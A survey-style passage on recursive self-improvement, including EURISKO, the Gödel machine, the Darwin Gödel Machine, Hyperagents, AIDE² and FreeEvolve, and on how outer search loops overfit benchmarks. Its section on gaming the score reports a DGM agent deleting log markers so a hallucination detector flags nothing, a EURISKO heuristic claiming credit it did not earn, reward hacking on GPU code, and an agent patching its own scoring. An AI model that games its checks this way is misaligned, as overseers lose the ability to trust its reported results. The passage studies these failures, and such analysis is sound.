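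Each level of search also multiplies the computation required. Chalmers's search tested up to 40,000 formulas on 20 tasks each, so one run trained up to 800,000 small networks. Comparing 100 versions of that search would mean training up to 80 million networks, and comparing 100 ways of making that comparison would mean training up to eight billion.

There are three main ways to end the regress:

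- *A fixed top level.* People design the highest level and leave it alone.
- *Proof.* The system may change any part of itself, including the part that makes the changes, but only after proving that the change will help.
- *Measured results.* The system may change itself without a proof, and a test decides whether the change stays.

Most methods in the earlier sections have a fixed top level. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proposes another such design but does not test it. One agent does a task, others improve that agent, and a top-level agent improves the whole process but never changes itself.

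### Meta-evolution and EURISKO

Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis applied genetic programming, an evolutionary search over computer programs, to itself. Programs at one level solved tasks, programs at the next level evolved better ways of producing those programs, and further levels did the same for the level below. Schmidhuber called this meta-evolution. According to Schmidhuber's *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026), computation then cost about 100 million times as much as it does today.

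Schmidhuber reserves the term *recursive self-improvement* for systems whose learning algorithm is written in a language that can express any computation and has instructions that can change any of the algorithm's own code. Schwefel's evolving step sizes don't meet this standard because the rest of the procedure stays the same.

EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built around 1980, came closer. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to find interesting ideas. It stored the heuristics in the same form as the ideas they worked on, so a heuristic could modify other heuristics or itself. Each heuristic had a worth score, which rose when it contributed to a valuable discovery.

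One new heuristic soon reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic produced a valuable conjecture, and had discovered nothing itself. Penalty weights that evolve along with a solution have the same weakness.

Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because EURISKO's heuristics could edit the whole program, including any safeguards. He eventually put a small part of the code out of their reach. EURISKO accepted changes based on measured results, but it still needed this fixed code to protect the measurements.

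### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) requires a proof before every change to its own code. The machine runs its ordinary program alongside a proof searcher. The searcher starts with axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its code, what its designers know about the environment, and a *utility function*, such as its expected total reward over the rest of its life. It looks for a proof that switching to some new program now would give a higher expected utility than keeping the current program and continuing the search. If it finds one, the machine switches. The new program can replace any part of the old code, including the proof searcher.

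The machine is protected from short-sighted changes because it compares each change with continuing to search. If a change would bring a small gain now but rule out a much better one later, waiting would have the higher expected utility, so no proof in favour of the small change could exist, provided that the axioms are true. Meta-gradients and population-based training lack this protection.

In the slot-machine example, the axioms must specify enough to define the expected number of coins. Suppose the axioms are that every payout rate is equally likely, that the rates never change, and that the player has 1,000 pulls. Every learning rule then has a definite expected number of coins, so the self-modifying machine could in principle prove that $(r-Q)/(n+2)$ earns more than $0.1\,(r-Q)$, if that is true. If the axioms don't specify how often the casino swaps the two rates, the expected number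 is undefined, and the machine can't prove that either rule is better.

Most practical changes are like the second case. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to a programming agent. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the language model behind the agent was trained, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the company's own account of that work, calls the Gödel machine's need for proofs impractical.

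### The success-story algorithm

In 1994, Schmidhuber had already proposed a method based on measured results for an agent that has only one life, and so can't replay the past to compare two versions of itself. The agent's policy includes instructions that change the policy, and some of these can alter how it makes later changes. The *success-story algorithm* determines which changes the agent keeps.

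The algorithm keeps a list of the changes still in force. For each, it records when the change happened, the total reward at that moment, and how to undo it. From time to time it calculates the average reward per step since each change. Every change must have a higher average than the one before it on the list, and the first must beat the average over the agent's whole life. If the latest change fails, the algorithm undoes it and checks the rest the same way.

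Suppose the agent changed itself at times 100 and 150. Its total reward was 30 at the first change and 60 at the second, and it is 75 now, at time 200.

| Measured from | Reward since then | Steps since then | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of life | 75 | 200 | 0.375 |
| Change at time 100 | 45 | 100 | 0.45 |
| Change at time 150 | 15 | 50 | 0.30 |

The average since time 150 is lower than the average of 0.45 since time 100, so the algorithm undoes the later change. It keeps the earlier one because 0.45 is higher than the lifetime average of 0.375.

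The algorithm can still undo the earlier change. If the agent earns only 0.2 per step from now on, its total at time 300 will be 95. Its average since time 100 will then be 0.325, still just above its lifetime average of 0.317. By time 400, the average since time 100 will have fallen to 0.283, below the lifetime average of 0.288, and the algorithm will undo this change too.

Because the average is taken from the time of a change until the present, it includes rewards from everything the change made possible. A change that brings no reward directly but helps the agent make better changes later can therefore survive. A benchmark score taken straight after the change would not include that benefit.

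However, the algorithm can't distinguish a bad change from bad luck. If the casino had lowered its payouts at time 150, the algorithm would have undone the second change even if it was good. The comparison rule is also fixed. Schmidhuber reports that the method worked well in challenging experiments on the small computers of the time.

### Networks that change their own weights

A neural network can also contain its own learning rule. In a *self-referential weight matrix*, which Schmidhuber described in 1993, the network's outputs include instructions for changing its own weights. Because those weights also produce the instructions, each change affects how the network makes later changes.

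The original design read and changed individual weights, which is awkward in a large network. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, replaced this with a single operation. Leaving out some rescaling of the inputs, a matrix of weights $W$ receives an input $x$ and produces four things:

$$(y,\;k,\;q,\;\beta) = Wx, \qquad W \leftarrow W + \sigma(\beta)\,(Wq - Wk)\,k^{\top}.$$

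Here $y$ is the network's ordinary output. The vector $k$ selects a pattern, and the network moves its response to that pattern from the current value, $Wk$, towards $Wq$. The function $\sigma$ turns $\beta$ into a step size between 0 and 1.

This is the delta rule again, with the network supplying its own target and step size. Suppose one entry of the response to $k$ is 0.2, the target is 0.8, the step size is 0.5, and $k$ has length one. After the update, that entry is 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5. The next input passes through the changed matrix, which may produce a different pattern, target and step size.

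The regress still ends at a fixed level, because ordinary gradient descent over many training tasks finds the network's starting weights for each new task, and people wrote the formula by which the network then updates them. Irie and colleagues tested the design on learning new image classes from a few examples and on several ProcGen games at once.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, tried to remove that outer gradient descent. They kept a collection of self-modifying networks and gave more running time to those that earned more reward, so networks that improved themselves got more chances to improve again. With this method, a network learned to solve slot-machine problems and simple control tasks. They also showed why such a network has to reuse the same weights in many places. Otherwise, a network with a million weights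 would need to control a million separate changes, which takes more weights than it has. The rule for sharing out running time is still fixed, but it is much simpler than an optimiser.

In 2021, Metz and colleagues started with a population of randomly initialised neural-network optimisers and let them train themselves, using a form of population-based training to choose among them. Later work has mostly used gradient descent for the outer search. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, trained self-referential networks to learn tasks in sequence without forgetting earlier ones. *Nested Learning* (2025), by Behrouz and colleagues at Google, introduced Hope, a self-modifying network for language modelling.

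### Agents that edit their own scaffolds

Self-modification became easier to test once language models could write code. In the four systems below, the search keeps the models' weights fixed and changes the *scaffold*, which is the prompts, tools and control code around the model. Some papers call the scaffold a harness.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with benchmark scores. It starts with one programming agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round:

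1. The program picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but any agent can be picked.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent tries ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more, and the most promising agents get a longer test.
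4. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The last step lets the search recover from temporary setbacks. In the main run, the final agent's line of descent included two agents that scored below their parents. A search that always built on the best agent so far would have dropped that line.

The DGM's first agent could only view or replace whole files. Over 80 rounds, its agents gained the ability to view a file by line and replace exact strings. They also began to make several attempts at a task and ask a language model to choose the best. A run took about two weeks.

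The DGM assumes that as an agent gets better at its task, it also gets better at improving itself. This holds mainly for programming, because rewriting an agent is itself a programming task. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that an agent that got better at writing poetry would not get better at improving itself as a result. Their system, Hyperagents, puts the code that does the task and the code that edits agents into one program, so an agent can rewrite both.

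In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe their system AIDE², in which one agent rewrites a second agent that improves code for machine learning and related tasks. Their company, Weco AI, first reported the system in July 2026. In *FREEEvolve*, Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026) instead let an agent organise the whole search. The agent follows a text file of instructions, called an evolution skill, and decides which tasks to test, how often to repeat a test and when to stop. An outer search improves that file, judging each version by the agents it produces.

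| System | What the search could edit | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DGM | The programming agent's prompts, tools and workflow | The model, the tasks, the choice of parents, and the procedure that tells an agent what to improve |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the agent that edits it | The model, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |
| AIDE² | The research agent's prompts, memory and search method | The models, the tasks, the rule for accepting changes and, in the main run, the agent that proposed them |
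| FreeEvolve | A worker agent's scaffold and the instructions for improving workers | The models, the tasks, the scoring and the instructions that guide the outer search |

None of these systems changed how its language model learns. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later DGM could rewrite the model's training code, but they left this out because training a model is expensive.

Many of the changes were also familiar. AIDE²'s final agent uses UCB1, the hand-designed slot-machine rule, to choose among five approaches to writing a solution, such as cautious edits or complete rewrites. It also gives the model a short summary of its past attempts instead of the full history, which made prompts about 50 times shorter on two benchmarks. Shorter prompts cost less, so a fixed budget allows more attempts.

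### Results on unseen tasks

The DGM raised its score on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in Python projects, from 20% to 50%. The search chose agents using some of the same tasks, so the gain partly reflects selection. Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, provides better evidence because most tasks in the full benchmark were unseen. The score there rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench reached 28.9% on Polyglot without having seen any of it. The agent that evolved on Polyglot transferred less well, scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench.

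The improved scaffold also worked with other models. The DGM's search used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with Claude 3.7 Sonnet its final agent solved 59.5% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the first agent.

Hyperagents matched the DGM's gain on programming and also worked in areas where the original DGM failed. In one of these areas, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Its accuracy on new papers rose from 0 to 71%, but the first agent scored 0 because it didn't answer in the required format. A fairer baseline is an existing hand-built reviewer, which scored 63%.

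In the other area, agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. They practised on walking forward and then had to write a reward for raising the robot's body as high as possible. Hyperagents scored 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 from rewarding height directly, and its robots usually learned to jump instead of standing tall. A version of the DGM adapted by hand to both areas scored 59% in the first and 0.348 in this one. The differences from Hyperagents were not statistically significant, so the experiment mainly shows that Hyperagents did not need the manual adaptation.

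AIDE² accepted seven of 99 proposed changes in eight days. Srikanth and colleagues then tested agents from the run on four benchmarks that the run had not used, and compared them with an agent that people at Weco AI had developed over two years.

| Benchmark | First agent | Agent from step 47 | Final agent (step 85) | Human-designed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
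| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

AIDE²'s final agent clearly outperforms the simple agent it started from on all four tests, but the evidence that it beats human design is weaker. Its lead over the human-designed agent is small on MLE-Bench and within the noise on FML-Bench, and the weather result comes from one task with three runs. The lead is large on ALE-Bench, but the human-designed agent did no better than the starting agent there, so it was not a strong baseline.

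A better scaffold can sometimes make up for a weaker model. On ALE-Bench, with $20 per run, the final agent scored 1,858 using Gemini 3 Flash, while the first agent scored 1,796 using Claude Fable 5, a much more expensive model. On MLE-Bench, the scaffold mattered less, and the final agent's scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5's score.

FreeEvolve improved its worker agents on held-out tasks from all four benchmarks. Scores rose from 33.3% to 51.7% on customer-service conversations ($\tau^3$-bench), from 55.4% to 69.1% on grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2), and from 61.0% to 81.6% on unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3). On command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1), scores rose only from 80.9% to 82.5%, while GEPA, a method with a hand-designed search loop, reached 84.7%. Hyperagents, which Kong and colleagues ran on the same four benchmarks, gained between 1.6 and 11.1 points.

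Each method searched only once per benchmark, so the variation between searches is unknown. The $\tau^3$-bench test also had only 29 tasks, and the gain there was about five tasks. FreeEvolve always had 24 hours, while the other methods stopped after five rounds without progress, sometimes in less than half that time. The extra time could explain part of FreeEvolve's lead on $\tau^3$-bench, but it is less likely to explain the lead on ARC-AGI-3, where FreeEvolve got further with fewer than half the tokens (the units of text a model processes).

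The language model that runs the search also has to be capable enough. When Kong and colleagues used the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to run the search on $\tau^3$-bench, the worker's score rose from 35.0% to 52.2% on the tasks used in the search but fell from 33.3% to 32.2% on the held-out tasks.

### Gaming the score

The clearest case of cheating among the four systems came from a side experiment with the DGM. Its agents sometimes *hallucinated* tool use, for example by writing a log of tests they had never run. Zhang and colleagues wanted to see whether self-modification could fix this, so they scored agents with a detector that relied on markers in the logs. According to *Darwin Godel Machine*, an online tutorial about the system, the DGM learned to raise its score by removing the markers. The detector then flagged nothing, although the agent was still hallucinating. As with EURISKO,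 the editable code included something the score depended on.

Hiding the final test from the agents is not enough to prevent this. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues hid it in Hyperagents, but note that the agents could still have gamed the scores used during the search.

AIDE² shows the research agent a public score while it works on a task, but the outer loop evaluates the agent by a private score on hidden data. An agent gains nothing by exploiting quirks of the public score, so selection favours agents whose solutions generalise.

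Srikanth and colleagues tested this on a new kind of task, writing faster code for graphics processors. The agents saw how fast each piece of code ran by itself. The researchers then put the code into a program that trains a neural network, and counted it as reward hacking if it crashed or lost more than half of its speed gain. Out of 38 cases, they counted 21 (55%) for the first agent, 12 (32%) for the final one, and 15 (39%) for the human-designed agent. The drop from 21 to 12 is substantial, but the difference of three cases between the final agent and the human-designed one could easily be chance. The counts also include code that failed in the training program for reasons other than reward hacking.

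Weco AI's first report had given a fall from 63% to 34%, according to the newsletter The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026). Both sets of figures show a fall, but nobody has established which of the seven changes caused it. One change reminded the model that hidden data would decide the score. Another added a rule against picking solutions that had scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed the runs, they found that the rule had never changed which solution was picked.

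The final agent also altered the scoring. On one task, a fault in the scoring program made every test fail whenever one did, and the agent added a patch to stop this. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a sign of good behaviour, because the agent repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. The patch did fix a real fault, but it could also raise the agent's own grade. It shows that the agent's code could affect a score that was supposed to be out of its reach, and the agent could have made a harmful change in the same way.

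Kong and colleagues checked for one kind of cheating in FreeEvolve by searching the files from each run for the names of held-out tasks. They found no sign that an agent had looked for those tasks. This check would miss an agent that exploited a weakness in how the training tasks were scored.

### Getting better at improving

Self-modification can speed up progress only if agents become better at producing improved agents. Benchmarks measure how well an agent performs tasks, so a higher score does not show that this has happened. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (2026) makes the same distinction and finds evidence of better improvement procedures only in limited settings.

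An agent that solves more tasks can still produce worse descendants. Suppose agent A solves 40% of tasks and its descendants average 30%, while agent B solves 35% and its descendants average 45%. A search that ranks agents only by their own scores would choose A, although B is the better parent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to the DGM, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which addresses this problem by guiding its search by the results of an agent's whole line of descendants. The success-story algorithm follows the same principle by crediting early changes for later rewards.

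To test whether later agents were better at making improvements, Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran a version of the DGM in which the first agent made all the edits. Scores rose early and then levelled off, while the full DGM kept improving. This suggests that the later agents were better editors as well as better programmers. In a similar comparison, a version of Hyperagents with a fixed editor scored 0 on paper review and 0.213 on robot rewards, well below the full system.

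Hyperagents also provided a more direct test. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took editing agents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards, froze them, and gave them 50 attempts to produce an agent for a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. These are the typical gains in accuracy over five runs:

| What came from the earlier runs | Gain after 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
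| The task agent only | 0.10 |
| The editing agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the editing agent, which had acquired a record of each version's score and a memory of lessons from earlier changes. One entry in the memory described a change that had gone too far and made the paper reviewer accept 94% of papers.

The test probably overstates the difference. The starting agent for the mathematics task scored 0 because it answered in the wrong format, as in paper review, so an editing agent that had learned to check the format could make a large gain with one simple fix. The evolved editors gave a faster start, but their advantage shrank with time. When all agents could keep modifying themselves for 200 rounds, those with evolved editors reached 0.64 and those that started from nothing reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant.

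AIDE²'s main run can't show an improvement of this kind, because the human-designed agent proposed all 99 changes. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They had the best agent from the first 50 steps propose changes in three runs of 50 steps each, and compared it with the human-designed agent in the same role. The average final scores were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the human-designed one. The evolved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps and the human-designed one after about 40, but the runs varied too much for three of each to establish a difference between the agents. More runs would have been too expensive.

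FreeEvolve's test is better controlled. Kong and colleagues gave the same fresh worker agent and the same budget to three versions of the evolution skill: the short file that people had written, a language model's rewrite of that file made without experimental results, and the product of the outer search. They then measured each improved worker on held-out tasks.

| Benchmark | Worker before improvement | Human-written skill | Rewrite without data | Evolved skill |
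|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau^3$-bench | 33.3% | 33.3% | 37.9% | 47.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 55.4% | 56.5% | 56.8% | 59.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 61.0% | 61.7% | 64.5% | 70.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 80.9% | 81.4% | 78.7% | 83.1% |

No improved worker carried over from the outer search, so the extra gains must come from better instructions for improving workers. The evolved files included instructions, for instance, to choose new tests based on earlier failures and to confirm a promising result before relying on it. The human-written file didn't specify how to make such decisions, which makes it an easy baseline to beat. The gains on ARC-AGI-2 and Terminal-Bench are also small compared with the variation between repeated tests.

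The skills transferred unevenly between benchmarks. A skill evolved on $\tau^3$-bench raised the ARC-AGI-2 score to 64.3%, more than the skill evolved on ARC-AGI-2 did, but lowered the Terminal-Bench score to 76.5%. A skill evolved on both $\tau^3$-bench and Terminal-Bench beat the human-written one on all four benchmarks.

FreeEvolve's top level was still fixed, because the outer search always followed its own copy of the human-written instructions and never used the evolved skill. The experiment therefore tests a single step, from a human-written method of improving agents to a better one. To test whether improvement accelerates, researchers would need to run the next outer search with the evolved skill, run another with the skill that search produces, and check whether the gains grow.

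## How the outer loop overfits or exploits its benchmarks

An outer loop keeps whichever candidate scores best, but a candidate can score well without being good. The slot-machine player illustrates the four ways this can happen.

- *A lucky result.* A player with a mediocre step size hits a good run of payouts while the program is scoring it. If the program scores the same player again, the advantage disappears.
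- *Fitted seeds.* A *random seed* is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same "random" events. If the program scores every player on the same five seeds, the search may settle on a rule that suits those five sequences of payouts. Repeating the test on those seeds gives the same high score, but new seeds lower it.
- *Fitted tasks.* Machine A happens to be the better one in every training casino, and the search produces a player that always pulls A. The score stays high with new seeds and drops only in a casino where B is better.
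- *An exploited flaw.* A bug in the scoring program counts a coin twice whenever the player has just switched machines, so the search produces a player that switches constantly. Its score is high with any seed and in any casino, but it doesn't win more coins.

Each fault needs its own cure:

| Fault | More seeds | More tasks | A better evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky result | Cures it | Helps, since each task adds another measurement | No effect |
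| Fitted seeds | Cures it, if the seeds are new | Helps a little | No effect |
| Fitted tasks | No effect | Cures it, if the new tasks differ from the old ones | No effect |
| Exploited flaw | No effect | Helps only if the new tasks lack the flaw | Cures it |

### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose an outer loop tries 100 settings that all have a true score of 50, and each measured score includes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 55, which overstates its true score by 5 points. Averaging ten seeds per setting divides the noise by $\sqrt{10}$, to 0.63 points, and cuts the overstatement to about 1.6 points. The overstatement grows slowly as the loop tries more settings. With one seed each, it is 6.5 points for the best of 1,000 settings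 and 7.7 points for the best of 10,000.

Settings usually do differ in their true scores, and then noise also leads to worse choices. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the noise is still 2 points, and there is enough compute for 1,000 training runs.

| Plan | Winner's apparent lead over the average setting | Its real lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 settings, 1 seed each | 7.2 | 1.4 |
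| 100 settings, 10 seeds each | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 10 settings, 100 seeds each | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Of the three searches, the widest has the largest reported gain but the smallest real gain. A staged search that runs 500 settings once, then runs the best 50 on ten more seeds each, also takes 1,000 runs but does better than all three, with a real lead of roughly 2.5 points. Testing only the final winner on new seeds takes even less compute, but it corrects the reported score without changing which setting is selected.

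Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found overfitting in searches for agent scaffolds. Language models wrote scaffolds for answering competition mathematics questions, and each search picked the one that scored best on the 2024 questions. On the 2025 questions, the accuracy of every searched scaffold fell by more than 10%, while that of a plain majority vote over several answers fell by only about 5%. No search had selected the vote for its score, so its drop probably reflects harder questions. The searched scaffolds' additional drop seems to come from luck in their 2024 scores. When the researchers scored those scaffolds ten times instead of three, their accuracy on the 2024 questions was also lower than first reported.

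Reducing the noise in every scaffold's score to half a percentage point would have taken more than 60 attempts per question, at over 20 times the usual cost. Gideoni and colleagues instead recommend giving every scaffold a quick test and only the best fifth a longer one, which they estimate costs half as much as giving them all the longer test. The scaffold they chose with a staged test did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

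People who tune by hand also choose lucky results, often without counting how many options they tried. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) describes users who experiment informally with data preparation and don't realise that this is a form of tuning. The performance they report is then too optimistic. The same applies to a researcher who tries several versions of an outer loop and publishes the best, because the true number of candidates includes all those tested in the discarded versions.

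### Overtuning

An inflated score does little harm if the search still picks the right setting. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, therefore measure whether the search gave up a better setting for a worse one. Let $\lambda^*_t$ be the setting with the lowest validation error after $t$ trials, where validation error is the noisy measurement that guides the search. Let "test" be the true error on new data. Then

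$$\text{overtuning} = \text{test}(\lambda^*_t) - \min_{t' \le t}\,\text{test}(\lambda^*_{t'}).$$

The minimum covers only settings that led the search at some point, so a good setting that never led doesn't count. *Relative* overtuning divides this loss by the largest improvement that any of those leaders made over the first setting. Here is an invented search in which each new setting takes the lead:

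| Setting | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the default) | 20% | 21% |
| 2 | 16% | 15% |
| 3 | 14% | 17% |

The search ends with setting 3, although setting 2 was better. Overtuning is 17 − 15 = 2 points. Setting 2 had improved on the default by 6 points, so relative overtuning is 2/6, or about 0.33, which means a third of the improvement was lost. If setting 3 had a test error of 22%, relative overtuning would be 7/6, and the default would have been better than setting 3. Schneider and colleagues call values above 1 severe.

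They use "meta-overfitting" differently from the work on Lion, to mean the gap between the chosen setting's test and validation errors, which is 3 points in the table. Such a gap can exist without overtuning. If every setting's test error were 3 points above its validation error, the search would still rank the settings correctly.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed the results of seven large tuning studies, all on supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers. About 60% of the runs had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their progress. Overtuning was severe in about 10%. The rates differed greatly between studies. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs had some and more than 15% had severe overtuning.

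These percentages leave out the 38.5% of runs where tuning improved the test result by less than 0.001, because dividing by such a small number gives meaningless values. Some of the excluded runs never found anything better than the default, so any change from it could only worsen the result. The share of all tuning runs that end up worse than the default could therefore be higher or lower than 10%.

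More data and repeated cross-validation, which averages the score over many ways of splitting the data, made overtuning rarer and less severe. Longer searches made it more likely, but the effect levelled off. Stopping the search early helped only slightly, perhaps because it also prevents the search from reaching better settings.

### Tuning seeds and test seeds

Reinforcement learning is noisier than most supervised learning, because the seed affects the agent's starting weights, its experience and its exploration. *Quantity vs. Quality* (2020) warns that the setting that scores best in a search may not be the best when averaged over many seeds. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, measured the effect by tuning agents on one set of seeds and testing the chosen settings on another.

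They used PPO on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm, and SAC on Pendulum. The search methods were random search, PB2 and DEHB, an evolutionary method that screens settings with short training runs. Each cell gives the average score on the tuning seeds and then on the test seeds, and lower is better:

| Task and method | 1 tuning seed | 3 tuning seeds | 5 tuning seeds | 10 tuning seeds |
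|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, random search | 78, then 137 | 88, then 99 | 89, then 117 | 108, then 100 |
| Acrobot, PB2 | 305, then 354 | 301, then 411 | 229, then 472 | 405, then 474 |
| Acrobot, DEHB | 71, then 341 | 76, then 381 | 79, then 465 | 156, then 465 |
| Pendulum, random search | 89, then 168 | 151, then 159 | 135, then 398 | 145, then 150 |
| Pendulum, PB2 | 78, then 841 | 133, then 171 | 134, then 661 | 282, then 469 |
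| Pendulum, DEHB | 112, then 151 | 125, then 145 | 127, then 350 | 742, then 319 |

DEHB looked like the best method on Acrobot during tuning, but its settings did more than four times worse on the test seeds, where random search clearly beat it. Researchers who compared their own method's tuning scores with other methods' test scores could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

Using three tuning seeds instead of one improved the test results in four of the six rows. Using more than three did not help consistently, and with ten seeds even the tuning scores were often worse. Eimer and colleagues conclude that scoring each setting on many seeds makes the search harder when the budget is small. The results also varied widely between repeated searches, so individual cells in the table are unreliable.

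Seeds alone can hardly explain DEHB's results on Acrobot, though. An episode of Acrobot normally ends after 500 steps if the agent fails, so an average of 465 means most test runs failed. If a setting succeeds on one seed in ten, the chance that it succeeds on all five tuning seeds is one in 100,000, and these small searches tried far too few settings to find one by luck. Some other difference between the tuning and test runs probably contributed.

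Tuning can still help even when it overfits to seeds. In a second experiment, on three simulated robots and three ProcGen games, Eimer and colleagues gave DEHB 64 training runs and compared the methods on new seeds. DEHB ranked ahead of the hand-tuned settings on both the robots and the games, although people had used 810 runs to tune the ProcGen agent. But in one of the games, PB2 did about five times worse on the test seeds than on the tuning seeds.

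Eimer and colleagues recommend fixing separate tuning and test seeds before the search starts, giving every method the same tuning budget, and publishing both lists of seeds. This takes almost no extra work. For example, *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds 100,000 to each seed number during tuning.

Another option is to change the seeds during the search, so that no candidate benefits from the same ones for long. The drawback is that comparisons become noisier, because candidates no longer all share the same easy and hard starting positions. Schneider and colleagues found a similar trade-off in supervised learning. Drawing a new split of the data for each setting reduced overtuning in one case, which used a single validation split and a particular accuracy measure, but slightly increased it overall.

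### A limit on the error from a small set of tasks

Even a perfect measurement on each training task leaves uncertainty about new tasks. Suppose a search scores $k$ rules on $n$ tasks that come independently from the same distribution, with scores between 0 and 1. For one rule chosen in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that its average on the $n$ tasks differs from its true average by more than $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The probability that this happens to at least one of $k$ rules is at most $k$ times as large. Setting the total equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

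$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 candidates, 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$) and 57 tasks (the number of Atari games used to discover Disco57), the error can be as large as $\sqrt{\ln(40{,}000)/114}$, or about 0.3. A rule that averages 0.7 on the 57 tasks might have a true average of only 0.4.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the small number of tasks. The limit is 0.18 even with a single candidate, and lowering it to 0.05 for 1,000 candidates would take about 2,100 tasks. These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are smaller. For example, if each rule's scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.2, the luckiest of 1,000 unrelated rules would score about 0.09 above its true average.

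*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used 10,000 simulated experiments to examine the effect of tuning on few environments. Each experiment tuned agents on a random subset of six environments and then compared them on all six. The conclusions varied much less with three tuning environments than with two. With two, they varied even more when tuning used three seeds instead of 100.

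### Adaptive search and related tasks

The formula assumes that the list of candidates was fixed before any scoring. An evolutionary search builds each generation from the winners of the last, so its candidates depend on the training tasks. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) state in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that, with this dependence, the worst-case error for questions with two possible answers grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$. With 1,000 candidates and 57 tasks, $\sqrt{k/n}$ is about 4, which is too large to be a useful limit for scores between 0 and 1.

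A test with 10,000 yes-or-no questions and random correct answers shows how adaptive search can overfit a benchmark. Among 1,000 random answer sheets, the best will score about 51.6%. If we reverse every answer on each sheet that scored below 50%, then combine all 1,000 sheets by majority vote, the combined sheet scores about 60%. This happens because the sheets are now slightly better than chance on these questions, and the vote adds up their advantages. On new questions, the combined sheet would still score about 50%. An outer loop that keeps combining slightly lucky candidates can raise its benchmark score in the same way without getting better at new tasks.

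Adding noise to the scores that the search receives limits overfitting to the test data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives a method for reusing test data that provably avoids this overfitting. Mania, Miller and colleagues write in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) that, in the worst case, adding noise allows quadratically more candidates to be evaluated on the same test data.

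The formula also assumes independent tasks, but benchmark tasks often share a simulator, a scoring system or a style of level. If the 57 games were slight variations on nine games, $n$ would be 9 and the limit would rise from 0.3 to 0.77. Atari games are also not a random sample from any wider set of tasks, so we can't use the formula to predict how a rule that did well on them will do on robots.

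Similarity between *candidates* has the opposite effect. If two rules behave alike, they get lucky on the same tasks, so testing both adds little chance of error. Mania and colleagues compared 66 image-recognition models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of pictures. If the models' mistakes had been unrelated, the figure would have been 62%. By accounting for this similarity, they could guarantee accurate scores for about four times as many models on the same test set. Most candidates in an evolutionary search are edited copies of one another, so they are probably similar too, which weakens the case for expecting worst-case overfitting from adaptive search.

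### Little overfitting on Kaggle

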